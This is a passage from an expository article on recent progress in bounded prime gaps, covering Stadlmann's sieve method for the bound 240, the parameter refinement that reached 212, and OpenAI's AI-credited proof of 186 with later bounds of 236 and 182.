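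No theorem ruled out going further in the same way. Polymath's upper limit for the enlarged problem is (k/(k − 1)) log(2k − 1), which is about 4.69 for k = 50 and stays above 4 down to k = 24. But the computation was already hard at k = 50, where Polymath needed polynomials of degree up to 27 and two weeks of computation. Polymath mentioned that further computation might establish k = 49. The best functions for the enlarged region are probably piecewise polynomials, which have different formulas on different parts of the region, and nobody knew how to integrate these efficiently in about 50 variables.

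Polymath also tried several sieves that were not of Selberg's type, but none did better. Estimates like Zhang's did not help either. They go beyond √x, but only for moduli without large prime factors. Stadlmann explains that when the aim was to find just two primes, the loss from restricting the support in this way outweighed the gain from the extra range in Polymath's approach. The only result about primes in arithmetic progressions needed for the bound of 246 was therefore the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, from the 1960s.

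### What stronger conjectures would give

If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, θ can be as close to 1 as one likes, and the condition Mₖ > 4 becomes Mₖ > 2. Five entries are then enough, because M₅ is at least 2.00714. The tuple (0, 2, 6, 8, 12) has diameter 12, so Maynard obtained H₁ ≤ 12. The older GPY weights had given 16 under the same conjecture. *Small gaps between almost-twin primes* (2024) treats such conditional results as a way to understand the strengths and limitations of sieve methods, since they show how much of a bound is due to the sieve and how much to our limited knowledge of the primes. On that reading, most of the difference between 246 and 12 came from the level of distribution.

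Functions on the ordinary simplex can't work for four entries, because M₄ is at most 1.8484. Polymath's enlargement doesn't help either, because it relied on the total weight allowing larger moduli than the prime count does. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, the moduli in the prime count already go up to nearly x.

The generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture makes the enlargement possible again. It extends the claim of even spread from the primes to a large class of other sequences formed by multiplying the members of two suitable sequences together. One can then evaluate the total weight even where simply counting whole numbers no longer works. With four entries, a function simple enough to check by hand gives a ratio above 2.0055. With three entries, Polymath had to divide the region into 60 polyhedra and use a separate polynomial on each. The resulting ratio exceeds 2 by only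 about 0.00000006, but this is enough because the calculation is exact. Under the conjecture, every admissible triple therefore contains two primes infinitely often, and (0, 2, 6) gives H₁ ≤ 6.

A variant of the argument shows that, under the same conjecture, either the twin prime conjecture is true or every sufficiently large even number is within 2 of a sum of two primes. The second statement is nearly Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

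### The parity obstacle

A sieve of this kind can't get below 6, even with the strongest of these conjectures. The reason is the parity problem, and the argument for it goes back to Selberg. Let L(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. Every prime has L = −1. So if n and n + 2 are twin primes, L(n)L(n + 2) = 1, and the factor

1 − L(n)L(n + 2)

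is 0. For any other n the factor is either 0 or 2, and its average should be 1, because the signs L(n) seem to behave like coin tosses.

If someone had a sieve proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, we could multiply each weight in it by this factor. The proof uses only information about how whole numbers, primes and similar sequences spread over remainders. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the factor leaves these counts almost unchanged, so every step of the proof should still work. It would then show that some twin primes have positive weight. But the factor gives every pair of twin primes weight 0, so the proof can't exist.

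Polymath adapted this argument to show why 4 is also out of reach and 6 is not. For the tuple (0, 2, 6), use the factor

(1 − L(n)L(n + 2)) × (1 − L(n + 2)L(n + 6)).

The factor is 0 whenever n and n + 2 are both prime, and also whenever n + 2 and n + 6 are both prime. It therefore removes pairs of primes that are 2 or 4 apart, but a pair 6 apart can survive. For example, when n = 23, the three numbers are 23, 25 and 29, with signs −1, 1 and −1, and the factor is 4. When n = 29, the factor is 0 because 29 and 31 are both prime. A sieve can therefore still detect two primes in the triple, as long as it allows for them being 6 apart.

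Polymath calls this argument informal and heuristic because nobody has proved that the signs are as random as it assumes. It is strong evidence against one type of proof, but not evidence against the twin prime conjecture itself. It also does not rule out proving a bound of 6 from the ordinary Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, a weaker assumption, although Polymath could not get below 12 with it.

To get past the obstacle, a proof would need information that the extra factor would change. One candidate is an estimate for how often n + 2 is prime when n is a product dm and d and m have separate weights. Polymath thought good estimates of this type would soon lead to a proof of the twin prime conjecture, but knew of no plausible way to obtain them. Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec obtained such estimates in a different problem, when they proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴.

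## How Stadlmann reached 240

Stadlmann found a way to combine the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, which had been enough to prove a bound of 246, with Zhang-type estimates. She let moduli exceed √x only if they had enough small prime factors for the Zhang-type estimates to apply.

### What the stronger estimates cost

Estimates of Zhang's type cover smooth moduli, whose prime factors are all below a small power of x, written x^δ. The proof of 240 uses δ = 0.028. If x is 10^100, then x^δ is about 630, so a smooth modulus is a product of primes below 630.

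Polymath (2014) proved in *New equidistribution estimates of Zhang type* that primes spread evenly for such moduli up to x^(1/2 + 7/300). Stadlmann raised the exponent to 1/2 + 1/40 in *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes* (2023). For x = 10^100, these limits are about 10^52.3 and 10^52.5, compared with about 10^50 for the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem.

Larger moduli allow a larger support for F, but they are products of the divisors in the sieve weights, so these divisors must be smooth too. The simplest way to ensure this is to forbid any single divisor larger than x^δ, which removes part of the support.

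Whether the exchange helps depends on how many primes are sought. H_m is the smallest distance that infinitely often contains m + 1 consecutive primes, so H₁ is the ordinary gap. Finding m + 1 primes in a tuple requires the weighted average number of primes to exceed m, so the condition Mₖ > 2/θ becomes Mₖ > 2m/θ. Since Mₖ grows like log k, the tuple needs roughly e^(2m/θ) entries, and even a slightly larger θ shortens it considerably when m is large.

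For large m, Maynard's bound, which uses only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, grows roughly like e^(4m). Polymath lowered the 4 to about 3.822 with an estimate for smooth moduli, the number theorists R. C. Baker and A. J. Irving lowered it to 3.815, and Stadlmann lowered it to 3.8075 in a 2023 paper. Each additional prime now multiplies the bound by about 45, compared with 55 for Maynard's. Stadlmann also gave explicit bounds for H₂ to H₅.

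For m = 1 the exchange did not improve the bound, and one likely reason is the length of the tuples. Three primes already require tuples with tens of thousands of entries. Most of the divisors are then tiny, so forbidding large ones weakens the result only slightly. With about 50 entries, it weakens the result more. Stadlmann's work on several primes had improved every record of this kind except the most famous one, H₁, because nobody knew how to use such estimates to improve it.

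### Joining two regions

Stadlmann describes each divisor dᵢ by the coordinate tᵢ = log dᵢ / log x. Maynard divides by log R instead, where R is about x^(1/4). His condition that the coordinates sum to at most 1 therefore becomes a sum of at most 1/4 on her scale, and the ratio of integrals must exceed 1 instead of 4.

Her plan is to let F be non-zero on the union of two regions. One is the familiar simplex,

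S_BV: all points with t₁ + … + tₖ ≤ 1/4.

The other is a thin layer on top of it,

S_Z is the set of points with 1/4 ≤ t₁ + … + tₖ ≤ 1/4 + ω whose coordinates larger than δ add up to at most b_m, where m is the number of such coordinates.

S_BV has no condition on individual coordinates. In S_Z, the total can be higher, but only a limited part of it can come from large coordinates.

The definitions do not fix the values of δ, ω and the limits b₁, b₂, …. The tests below use the final proof's values for δ and the limits: δ = 0.028, a limit of 0.15 for one or two large coordinates, and a limit of 0.17 for three or more. They also use ω = 0.0105, so the total can reach 0.2605. Each point tested has 49 coordinates.

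| Large coordinates | Each of the others | Total | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.245 | S_BV |
| One of 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.248 | S_BV |
| One of 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.2584 | S_Z |
| One of 0.2 | 0.0012 | 0.2576 | Neither |
| Two of 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.254 | Neither |
| Three of 0.055 | 0.002 | 0.257 | S_Z |

The two points with a coordinate of 0.2 are almost the same, but the second has a total above 1/4 and a large coordinate above the limit of 0.15. The last two rows show that the limit depends on the number of large coordinates. Three are allowed to add up to 0.165, but two are not allowed to add up to 0.16, because the same total is easier to handle in smaller pieces.

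For x = 10^100, a coordinate of 0.2 corresponds to a divisor of about 20 digits, and a coordinate of 0.005 to a divisor of about 3. A point in S_Z can therefore include a few large divisors, but the other divisors in the product must be below 630.

Charton and colleagues credit this change of shape with ending the twelve-year standstill. Enlarging the simplex without changing its shape would have produced moduli that no known estimate covers.

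### Moduli that the earlier estimates did not cover

The weights are squares, so each modulus combines the divisors from one point with those from another. If both points lie in S_BV, their totals add up to at most 1/2, and the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem applies. If at least one lies in S_Z, the modulus can exceed √x.

The mixed pairs cause the difficulty. A point in S_BV can have a single coordinate of 1/4, which stands for a divisor of size x^(1/4). If this divisor is prime, pairing the point with one in S_Z gives a modulus above √x with a prime factor far too large for the modulus to be smooth. Stadlmann's 2023 theorem requires smooth moduli, so it doesn't apply.

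Polymath's estimates required only that the moduli be densely divisible, a slightly weaker condition than smoothness. A densely divisible modulus has a divisor close to any chosen size. For example, neighbouring divisors of 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 never differ by more than a factor of 2. But 30,270 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 1,009 has no divisor between 30 and 1,009, and a modulus with a prime factor of size x^(1/4) can also lack divisors across a wide range.

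Stadlmann solved this by going back through the proofs and finding which divisors they actually use. If a proof needs only a divisor between 10 and 20, for instance, 30,270 is good enough because 15 divides it.

The proofs divide the primes into pieces, each of which counts products of two or more numbers of given sizes. If one of these numbers is close to N, the argument for most of the pieces writes the modulus as q × r, with r slightly smaller than N, and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This leaves two copies of q but only one of r, and the proof must then bound exponential sums, which are sums of complex numbers on the unit circle. The modulus must therefore have a divisor r of about the right size, but the method doesn't always need further divisors.

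She restated five estimates in this way. Three came from Polymath, one from Baker and Irving, and one from her 2023 paper. Three now require a single divisor in a given range. One of Polymath's requires two, r and a divisor u of what is left after dividing by r. The 2023 estimate has the most demanding condition, since r must also have a divisor of a prescribed size.

In some cases, the relaxation meant that Stadlmann had to use a simpler and potentially weaker bound on the exponential sums. Polymath, Baker and Irving had split the modulus once more to get a sharper bound, but hers does not require the extra factor. She also had to fix the sizes of several divisors in advance, because in the original proofs those sizes depended on a common factor that appears only halfway through the argument.

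The original proofs take up more than 50 pages, and Stadlmann lists only her changes to them. She recommends reading her text side by side with the older papers, and a reader who wants to check this part has to compare them almost page by page.

#### Finding the divisors

The limits on large coordinates guarantee that the moduli have the required divisors. For example, with x = 10^100 as before, a modulus of about 50 digits might have two large factors, of 15 and 10 digits, with the rest a product of primes below 630. Suppose an estimate needs a divisor of between 37 and 40 digits. The product of the two large factors has about 25 digits, and multiplying it by the small primes one at a time adds at most 2.8 digits at each step. The target range is 3 digits wide, so the product can't skip over it.

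A modulus with a 45-digit prime factor would have no suitable divisor, because any divisor that included this factor would be too long and any other would be too short. The large coordinates therefore need a limit. For estimates that require several divisors, one first has to distribute the large factors among them without making any too long, and then multiply each divisor by small primes until it is long enough.

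The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem also allows the worst remainder for each modulus separately, whereas the newer estimates fix one number a and use its remainder for every modulus. In the sieve, however, the remainder depends on the divisors. Stadlmann adapted a technique from Polymath's work on the bound of 246. It uses the Chinese remainder theorem to construct a large collection of numbers a that together produce all the necessary remainders. Averaging the estimate over this collection controls the error.

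### A smaller function in place of the primes

The proofs divide the primes into pieces, and even the relaxed estimates may fail for some of the pieces. The method in Stadlmann's paper can avoid them by counting something slightly smaller than the primes.

Let 1_P(n) be 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise. A minorant is a function ρ(n) that is never larger than 1_P(n), so it is at most 1 at primes and at most 0 elsewhere. If the values of ρ at n + h₁, …, n + hₖ add up to more than 1, at least two of the numbers n + h₁, …, n + hₖ must be prime. The sieve argument therefore works with ρ in place of 1_P, as long as ρ is spread evenly over the remainders.

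Glyn Harman's sieve constructs such a function by decomposing 1_P into many pieces, keeping those with a good estimate, and discarding troublesome ones whose removal can only lower the function. Baker and Irving brought this technique to prime gaps, and Stadlmann used it in 2023 to reach an exponent of 0.5253 for smooth moduli. *Primes in arithmetic progressions to smooth moduli* (2025) raised the exponent for minorants to 65/123, about 0.5285.

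In the 2026 paper, the discarded pieces count certain products of exactly five primes. The constant c₁ is the share of the primes' total count that ρ loses when these pieces are discarded, and ρ is never less than −c₂. Stadlmann takes c₂ = 24 because one discarded piece can count a single number up to 4 times and another can count it up to 20 times.

A parameter ξ₂ determines whether this is necessary. The estimates have to cover products of two numbers that each lie between x^ξ₂ and x^(1 − ξ₂). A larger ξ₂ narrows this range, which makes the estimates easier, but it leaves gaps in the decomposition. The discarded products consist of five primes, each larger than x^(1 − 2ξ₂). If ξ₂ is at most 0.4, each prime would be larger than x^(1/5) and the product of five would be too large to be included in the count, so nothing is discarded and ρ is 1_P.

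The proof of 240 uses ξ₂ = 0.4, so it sets c₁ = c₂ = 0 and works with the primes themselves. It does not use the minorant from the general method.

### The inequality and the final parameters

Proposition 1 of the paper connects the estimates to the bound. If ρ meets the conditions above for all the moduli that a region produces, one needs a symmetric function F on this region with

(k(1 − c₁)J − kc₂K) / I > 1.

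H₁ is therefore at most the diameter of the shortest admissible k-tuple. I and J are the same kinds of integral as in the earlier proofs, but over the new region. Since F is symmetric, the k integrals for the primes are equal and sum to kJ. As in Polymath's proof, J covers only points where the other coordinates are below a limit.

The minorant makes K necessary. Polymath could drop the squared term b² because it was never negative. If ρ takes values as low as −24, that term can be negative, so one has to subtract the worst possible loss, which K measures. In the proof of 240, K disappears and the condition is just kJ/I > 1.

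Stadlmann's general region consists of several bands, each with its own range for the total and its own limits on large coordinates. The final proof needs only one. Its parameters are ε = 0.0075, A = 0.253 and δ = 0.028, and the region contains all points for which

- the coordinates add up to less than A + ε = 0.2605, and
- the coordinates larger than 0.028 add up to at most 0.15 if there are one or two of them, or at most 0.17 if there are more.

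This is simpler than the union in her introduction, because the limits on large coordinates now apply everywhere. A point with one coordinate of 0.2 and a total of 0.248 belongs to S_BV but not to the final region. No divisor can be larger than x^0.15, so the prime factors of size x^(1/4) that made the mixed pairs difficult no longer occur. But the moduli still aren't smooth, and the proof still requires the relaxed estimates.

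On the same scale, Polymath's choice of ε = 1/25 becomes 0.01, which makes the two regions easy to compare.

| | Polymath's proof of 246 | Stadlmann's proof of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the tuple | 50 | 49 |
| Largest total of all coordinates | 0.26 | 0.2605 |
| Largest total of the other coordinates in J | 0.24 | 0.2455 |
| Largest moduli in the prime count | about x^0.5 | about x^0.506 |
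| Limit on large coordinates | None | 0.15 or 0.17 |

The main gain is in J, which now covers points whose other coordinates add up to as much as 0.2455, so more of the region counts towards the primes. The outer edge of the region hardly moves. For x = 10^100, the moduli grow from 50 to 50.6 digits. This small extension more than makes up for the points lost through the limits on large coordinates.

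#### Checking the parameters by hand

The parameters are simple enough to check by hand. A modulus combines two points, so its large factors can account for at most 0.17 + 0.17 = 0.34 of the exponent. All but one of the estimates' conditions allow a single group to hold more than 0.34, so all the large factors can go into that group.

The remaining condition comes from Stadlmann's 2023 estimate. It holds if the large coordinates of both points can be split into two groups with limits of 0.32 and 0.07. If one of the points has at most two large coordinates, the total is at most 0.15 + 0.17 = 0.32, and a single group is again enough. If both have at least three, the smallest large coordinate of either point is greater than 0.028 and at most 0.17/3, or about 0.057, so it fits into the smaller group. The remaining large coordinates add up to less than 0.34 − 0.028 = 0.312 and fit into the larger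 group.

The limits of 0.15 and 0.17 must also be close together. Turning F into sieve weights involves integrating it outwards from each point, and the result is also non-zero at points with smaller coordinates than those where F is non-zero. These points must lie within the limits too. If three large coordinates add up to 0.17 and one of them shrinks below 0.028, the other two add up to less than 0.142, which is within the limit of 0.15. If the limit for three coordinates were 0.2, the other two could add up to more than 0.15. Stadlmann therefore requires that the limit rise by at most δ with each additional large coordinate.

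For this δ, the value A = 0.253 is almost as large as her conditions allow. One of them, apart from a negligible constant, is

ξ₂/4 + 11/16 − 3A ≥ δ.

With ξ₂ = 0.4 and δ = 0.028, A can be at most about 0.2532. This bound rises toward 0.2625 as δ approaches 0, and the moduli then approach x^0.525, matching the exponent 1/2 + 1/40 from her 2023 paper. But a smaller δ also means that more coordinates count as large and are subject to the limits. The proof of 240 uses only about a quarter of the extra range that her estimates allow for smooth moduli.

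### Exact integrals in 49 variables

What remains is to find a function F with kJ/I above 1. Stadlmann uses the eigenvalue method of the earlier proofs, with one matrix, M₁, for I and another, M₂, for kJ. A vector c, which holds the coefficients of F, gives the ratio

(c M₂ cᵀ) / (c M₁ cᵀ).

The entries of the matrices have to be exact, because small errors in them quickly lead to wrong results.

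The explicit formula for the ordinary simplex doesn't work with the limits on large coordinates, and standard software is too slow to replace it. According to Stadlmann, Mathematica can take 10 minutes or more for a polynomial in 10 variables, and the time appears to grow exponentially with the number of variables, which would make the calculation impractical with 49.

She therefore starts with two simpler kinds of region, in which the coordinates sum to at most 1 and are either all at most δ or all at least δ. Over each, the integral of a suitable polynomial is a polynomial in δ, with a formula that changes only when the whole-number part of 1/δ changes.

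Two variables are enough to see how this works. The area of the region where t₁ and t₂ are both between 0 and δ, with t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1, is

- δ² if δ is at most 1/2, because the sum then can't exceed 1, and
- −δ² + 2δ − 1/2 if δ is between 1/2 and 1, because the line t₁ + t₂ = 1 cuts off a corner of the square.

At δ = 1/2 both formulas give 1/4, and at δ = 1 the second gives 1/2, the area of the whole triangle. A program can store the two formulas' coefficients, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, −1/2), instead of integrating.

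Stadlmann found a recursion that produces the coefficients for k variables from those for k − 1 variables. Expanding a factor such as (1 − t₁ − … − tₖ)^b would create a huge number of terms, so she replaces it with an integral over a new variable, rescales the other variables, and reads off the new coefficients by comparing the two sides.

The next step combines small and large coordinates. Suppose r of the 49 coordinates are larger than δ and the rest are smaller. The program can calculate the integral over such points by multiplying a matrix on one side by the stored coefficients for the large coordinates and on the other by those for the small ones. In the final region, r can be at most 6, because seven coordinates above 0.028 would add up to more than 0.196, which exceeds the limit of 0.17. By symmetry it doesn't matter which coordinates are large, so there are only seven cases, from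 r = 0 to r = 6. J is more complicated because one coordinate appears in it twice.

After these changes, the program multiplies matrices instead of integrating. Many of the matrices are very large, and calculating all the entries of M₁ and M₂ can still take days. The program also needs a lot of memory, because Stadlmann designed it for speed. She chose her functions to fit these limits. Polymath had gone up to degree 27 for 50 entries, but she stopped at 21 or 19, depending on which of her two figures is right.

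For k = 49 she obtained a vector c with a ratio above 1, which proves H₁ ≤ 240.

The paper gives neither the decimal value of this ratio nor the vector, and Stadlmann had not yet released her code when she posted the paper. Readers could follow the theoretical part of the proof, but they had to write their own program to check the last inequality. The bound of 240 no longer depends on this step alone, since any valid proof of 212 or 186 also proves it.

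### A proof of concept

Stadlmann presents 240 as a proof of concept and attributes the modest improvement to limited time and resources. As evidence that the method can improve on 240, she cites the degree of the polynomials. She needed fewer functions for a tuple of 49 entries than Polymath had needed for one of 50, even though the inequality is harder to satisfy for a shorter tuple.

The lower degree is better evidence than the reduction from 246 to 240. Polymath had thought that further computation might establish k = 49 without new estimates, so the bound of 240 does not by itself prove that the new region was necessary. Adding more functions to the same region can't make the best ratio smaller, so with degree 27 the ratio for 49 entries would have been at least as high, and it might have exceeded 1 for a shorter tuple as well. On the day of the companies' announcements, theHigherGeometer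 took a similar view, writing that Stadlmann's improvement was so small because the technique was the novelty.

Much of the paper is also more general than the proof of 240 requires. Several bands could replace the single one, with looser limits on large coordinates where the total is smaller, which would restore some of the points of S_BV that the final region excludes. The minorant would permit values of ξ₂ above 0.4, and so larger moduli for the same δ, but would lose some of the primes.

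The limits of 0.15 and 0.17 were also convenient choices. She describes how a computer could search for better ones by going through a fine grid of possible large factors and testing whether each combination can be divided into the groups that the estimates require. A finer grid gives better limits but takes longer. She still expects nearly optimal values to be easy to find when there are only a few large factors. She skipped the search because values she could check by hand were enough to reach 240.

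## How the AI-assisted proofs reached 212 and 186

Axiom Math kept Stadlmann's method and found better parameters for it. OpenAI's proof reaches moduli above √x by a different method. It needs an estimate from her 2023 paper, but not the relaxed estimates she introduced to reach 240.

### Better parameters for Stadlmann's method

The paper on 212 has nine authors: François Charton, Letong Hong, Kenny Lau, Ken Ono, Guillaume Remy, Ho Chung Siu, Ashvin Swaminathan, Jesse Thorner and Yunzhou Xie. They prove that every admissible 45-tuple contains two primes infinitely often, and they list one with diameter 212. They take from Stadlmann the shape of the region, the relaxed estimates and the way of assembling divisors. An appendix lists their changes statement by statement.

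Much of their gain came from lowering δ, the size above which a coordinate counts as large. With ξ₂ = 0.4, Stadlmann's condition on A becomes 3A + δ ≤ 0.7875, so a smaller δ allows a larger A and larger moduli. Axiom Math lowered δ from 0.028 to 0.0164 and raised A from 0.253 to 0.257, which brings 3A + δ to 0.7874, just below the limit. The moduli go up to x^0.514, compared with x^0.506 in the proof of 240.

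The disadvantage of a small δ is that more coordinates count as large. A point in Axiom Math's region can have up to 13 large coordinates, compared with up to six in Stadlmann's. Axiom Math's region therefore has a separate limit for each number of large coordinates: 0.1554 for one, 0.1588 for two, 0.175 for three, and so on up to 0.2162 for ten or more. The limit can rise by at most δ at each step, and the increase from two to three large coordinates is close to that maximum.

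Stadlmann could check her limits by hand because, in most of the conditions, all the large factors of a modulus fitted into one group. With higher limits, the factors often have to go into several groups, and an arrangement that works for one combination of sizes can fail for another. Axiom Math's program covers the whole continuous range of sizes instead of the fine grid she had suggested. It divides the space of possible sizes into cells, finds one arrangement for each, and proves in exact arithmetic that the arrangement works throughout the cell. There are 91 possible pairs for the numbers of large factors on the two sides and five conditions for each pair, and the program succeeded in all 455 cases.

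One of Stadlmann's conditions, as printed, gives a group a negative limit when the modulus is slightly below √x, so Charton and colleagues apply it only from √x upward. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem covers moduli smaller than √x by a sufficient power of log x. For the narrow range in between, they show that the arrangement that works at √x still works with slightly smaller target intervals.

The last step again uses a ratio of integrals, which must exceed 4 on Maynard's scale and is about 4.00438. The authors obtained it with polynomials of degree at most 21, the limit that Stadlmann gives in her introduction. Their family contains 846 functions, and a degree limit of 27 would have given 2,526. Axiom Math thus removed four more entries without raising the degree.

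The draft retains traces of the search for parameters. Its discussion of the parameters uses A = 0.2565 and δ = 0.0179, while its table has 0.257 and 0.0164. Both pairs give 3A + δ = 0.7874. The proof of one lemma still mentions limits of 0.155 for one or two large coordinates and 0.17 for more, which are close to Stadlmann's. The team seems to have started near her parameters and then adjusted them while staying close to the limit of what her condition allows.

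The paper credits AxiomProver with the Lean certificate, which covers only the deduction from the main inputs. MathWorld lists no other disclosed use of AI for the bound of 212. The result is therefore by human authors, with a formal check written by an AI system, though models may also have helped with the programs or the choice of parameters.

### Moduli with enough small primes

OpenAI's paper proves the corresponding statement for 40 entries. The company is the only listed author, and the abstract ends with "The proof is due to GPT 6 Astra."

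The starting point is a suggestion Polymath made in 2014. Zhang-type estimates require only densely divisible moduli, a weaker condition than smoothness, but Polymath's sieve used smooth divisors. According to OpenAI, Polymath proposed using the weaker condition to enlarge the support, but saw that the integrals would be hard to evaluate for about 50 entries.

Stadlmann relaxed this requirement. OpenAI kept it and found conditions on the sieve's divisors that guarantee dense divisibility.

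Dense divisibility comes in degrees. A number is singly dense if it has a divisor within a factor Y of any chosen size. It is doubly dense if the divisor can also be chosen so that it, or the factor left over, is singly dense. Triple density adds another level of splitting. The stronger conditions let the estimates for primes reach larger moduli. In OpenAI's version, they reach about x^0.5185 for singly dense moduli, x^0.5214 for doubly dense ones and x^0.525 for triply dense ones.

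There is a convenient test, which OpenAI takes from Sarajian and Weingartner. Let Q be a product of different primes. Q is triply dense if every prime factor p larger than Y satisfies

p³ ≤ Y × (the product of the prime factors of Q that are smaller than p).

A large prime therefore does no harm if Q has enough smaller primes to go with it.

But each modulus Q is the least common multiple of two numbers, D and E, each the product of a list of divisors. Any D can be paired with any E, so the sieve needs separate conditions on D and E that together ensure that Q passes the test.

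OpenAI's solution is to split p³ into two factors, f(p) × g(p), and to use one in the condition on D and the other in the condition on E. Write D₊ for the product of the prime factors of D that are at least p, and define E₊ and Q₊ in the same way. The main conditions are

- f(p) × D₊ ≤ U for every prime p above Y that divides D, and
- g(p) × E₊ ≤ V for every prime p above Y that divides E.

Here f and g never decrease as p grows, and U × V is at most XY for some threshold X. Two extra inequalities cover the case where one of the numbers has no prime factor as large as p.

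This works because, for a large prime p dividing Q, the conditions together give p³ × D₊ × E₊ ≤ XY. Since Q₊ divides D₊ × E₊, it follows that p³ × Q₊ ≤ XY. If Q is larger than X, dividing by Q₊ gives p³ < Y × Q/Q₊. Q/Q₊ is the product of the smaller prime factors, so Q is triply dense.

The choice of f and g determines which side may contain the larger primes. For example, take X = 10^52 and U = V = 10^26, ignore Y, and suppose that D and E each have one large prime factor and otherwise only tiny ones.

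| How p³ is split between D and E | Largest prime allowed in D | Largest prime allowed in E |
|---|---|---|
| p^1.5 and p^1.5 | about 10^10.4 | about 10^10.4 |
| p and p² | 10^13 | about 10^8.7 |

OpenAI lets the split vary with p and uses this freedom in its numerical optimisation.

These conditions set a smaller maximum for each prime than Stadlmann's do, but they allow several large primes to have a larger product. With x = 10^100, her limit of 0.15 allows a single prime up to 10^15, while the even split in the table allows one only up to about 10^10.4. She limits the product of three or more large factors to 10^17, while the even split allows primes of 10^3 and above to have a product of up to about 10^21.5.

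OpenAI's weights can also depend on the individual prime factors of each divisor. Stadlmann's coordinates record only a divisor's size, so her proof treats a product of many tiny primes as large once it exceeds x^δ, even though the estimates handle such divisors easily. OpenAI's proof restricts only the primes above Y.

Some products need no condition. If D is so small that Q cannot exceed X for any permitted E, where X is just below √x, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem can cover the case instead. When E stays below about x^0.25, this can exempt every D up to roughly x^0.25. Stadlmann's final region has no such exemption.

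### Recovering part of a discarded square

Polymath, Stadlmann and Axiom Math all discarded the term b², which comes from pairing two long lists of divisors. OpenAI recovers part of it.

The tool is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any other quantity c that is not always zero,

Σ b² ≥ (Σ bc)² / Σ c²,

where the sums run over the n for which n + hᵢ is prime. If Σ c² is 9 and Σ bc is 6, for example, then Σ b² is at least 4, whatever else b does. So b² need not be calculated directly, as long as one can find a suitable c and evaluate the two sums on the right.

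OpenAI takes c to be the difference between two versions of a shorter divisor sum. One version allows products of divisors up to about x^0.2499, and the other up to x^0.251. The moduli in Σ c² go up to only x^0.502, so they are manageable. The moduli in Σ bc go up to x^0.5252997, just beyond the x^0.525 limit of the estimates for primes.

OpenAI covers the small excess with a minorant of exponent 0.5253 from Stadlmann's 2023 paper. The minorant equals 1 at every prime and is negative only at certain products of five primes. These negative values total, in absolute value, at most 1/50,000 of the number of primes. They can still matter once they are multiplied by sieve weights, so OpenAI bounds their effect separately with an upper-bound sieve and a second use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

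Unlike in Stadlmann's general method of 2026, the primes stay in the main sum, and the minorant only helps to evaluate the correction.

The remaining step is to prove a strict inequality between integrals for 40 entries. Stadlmann and Axiom Math calculated theirs with exact fractions. OpenAI's program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, so rounding cannot make a false inequality look true. The program is written in Python with the mathematical library FLINT. OpenAI also published a separate numerical certificate with the coefficients, algorithms and complete records of the calculation.

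### What the proof of 186 takes from Stadlmann

OpenAI cites two of Stadlmann's papers, which play very different roles. The 2023 paper, *On primes in arithmetic progressions and bounded gaps between many primes*, supplies both the minorant and the estimate that reaches x^0.525. The proof as written needs that estimate because its moduli reach x^0.5242 even before the correction for b², while Polymath's older estimate for smooth moduli ends at about x^0.5233.

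OpenAI had to extend Stadlmann's estimate from smooth to triply dense moduli, an adaptation her paper had indicated. OpenAI's footnotes also correct a few details in her construction of the minorant, such as an ordering condition on the prime factors, without changing the minorant.

OpenAI cites the paper on 240 as concurrent work, but its argument does not use Stadlmann's relaxed estimates, her limits on large coordinates or her method of integration. Both proofs use the general strategy of letting moduli exceed √x if they have enough small prime factors, but that idea goes back to Zhang, and Polymath had already suggested the version OpenAI developed. Comparing the proofs cannot show whether news of Stadlmann's result influenced OpenAI's decision to work on the problem.

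The table compares the three proofs by ingredient. The sizes for OpenAI are rounded, and its exact construction uses slightly smaller limits.

| | Stadlmann | Charton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the tuple | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| Largest product of all divisors | x^0.2605 | x^0.265 | x^0.2743 |
| Largest product in the shorter sum | x^0.2455 | x^0.249 | x^0.2499, or x^0.251 in the correction |
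| Largest moduli in the prime count | x^0.506 | x^0.514 | x^0.5242, or x^0.5253 in the correction |
| What the support restricts | Total size of the large divisors | The same, with ten different limits | Large primes, depending on the other prime factors |
| Estimates above √x | Five older estimates, relaxed | The same five | Polymath's and Stadlmann's, for densely divisible moduli |
| The term b² | Discarded | Discarded | Partly recovered |
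| Final inequality | Exact fractions | Exact fractions | Interval arithmetic |

OpenAI's companion paper on long gaps, also credited to Astra, uses a different technique. Freiberg describes it as a theorem on short translates that replaces the final stage of the older covering argument.

### The bounds of 236 and 182

Two manuscripts, one by Shiva Kintali and one by Song and Yue, reached 236, which requires 48 entries. According to MathWorld, Kintali took the analytic estimates from the literature and used exact arithmetic programs for the finite calculations. The AI systems therefore helped Kintali get a stronger bound from known estimates.

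As of December 2026, the best bound is 182. It comes from *Prime gaps at most 182*, which GPT-6 Astra wrote at Romyar Sharifi's prompting, and it requires 39 entries, one fewer than OpenAI's proof. The manuscript is probably a refinement of that proof, because its expository version has "fixed-profile" in the title and OpenAI calls the functions behind its weights "profile functions". The manuscript is also dated 4 September, one day after OpenAI released its paper.

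Later research has turned to groups of more than two primes. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, cites the preprints on 240, 236, 212 and 186 but not the one on 182, and does not lower the bound on H₁ further. The paper's main numerical results concern H₂ to H₅. It proves that H₂, the smallest distance within which three primes occur infinitely often, is at most 31,140. Stadlmann's earlier bound was 396,504. Lewulis also reports that a preprint by Annanay Kapila lowers the bound on H₂ to 20,370, using an enlarged support and the methods from OpenAI's paper that led to 186.

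AI played a more ordinary part in Lewulis's work. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested using the Laplace transform, which reduces the integrals in many variables to integrals in one variable. Several models helped write optimisation programs and check the arguments.

### New ideas and larger computations

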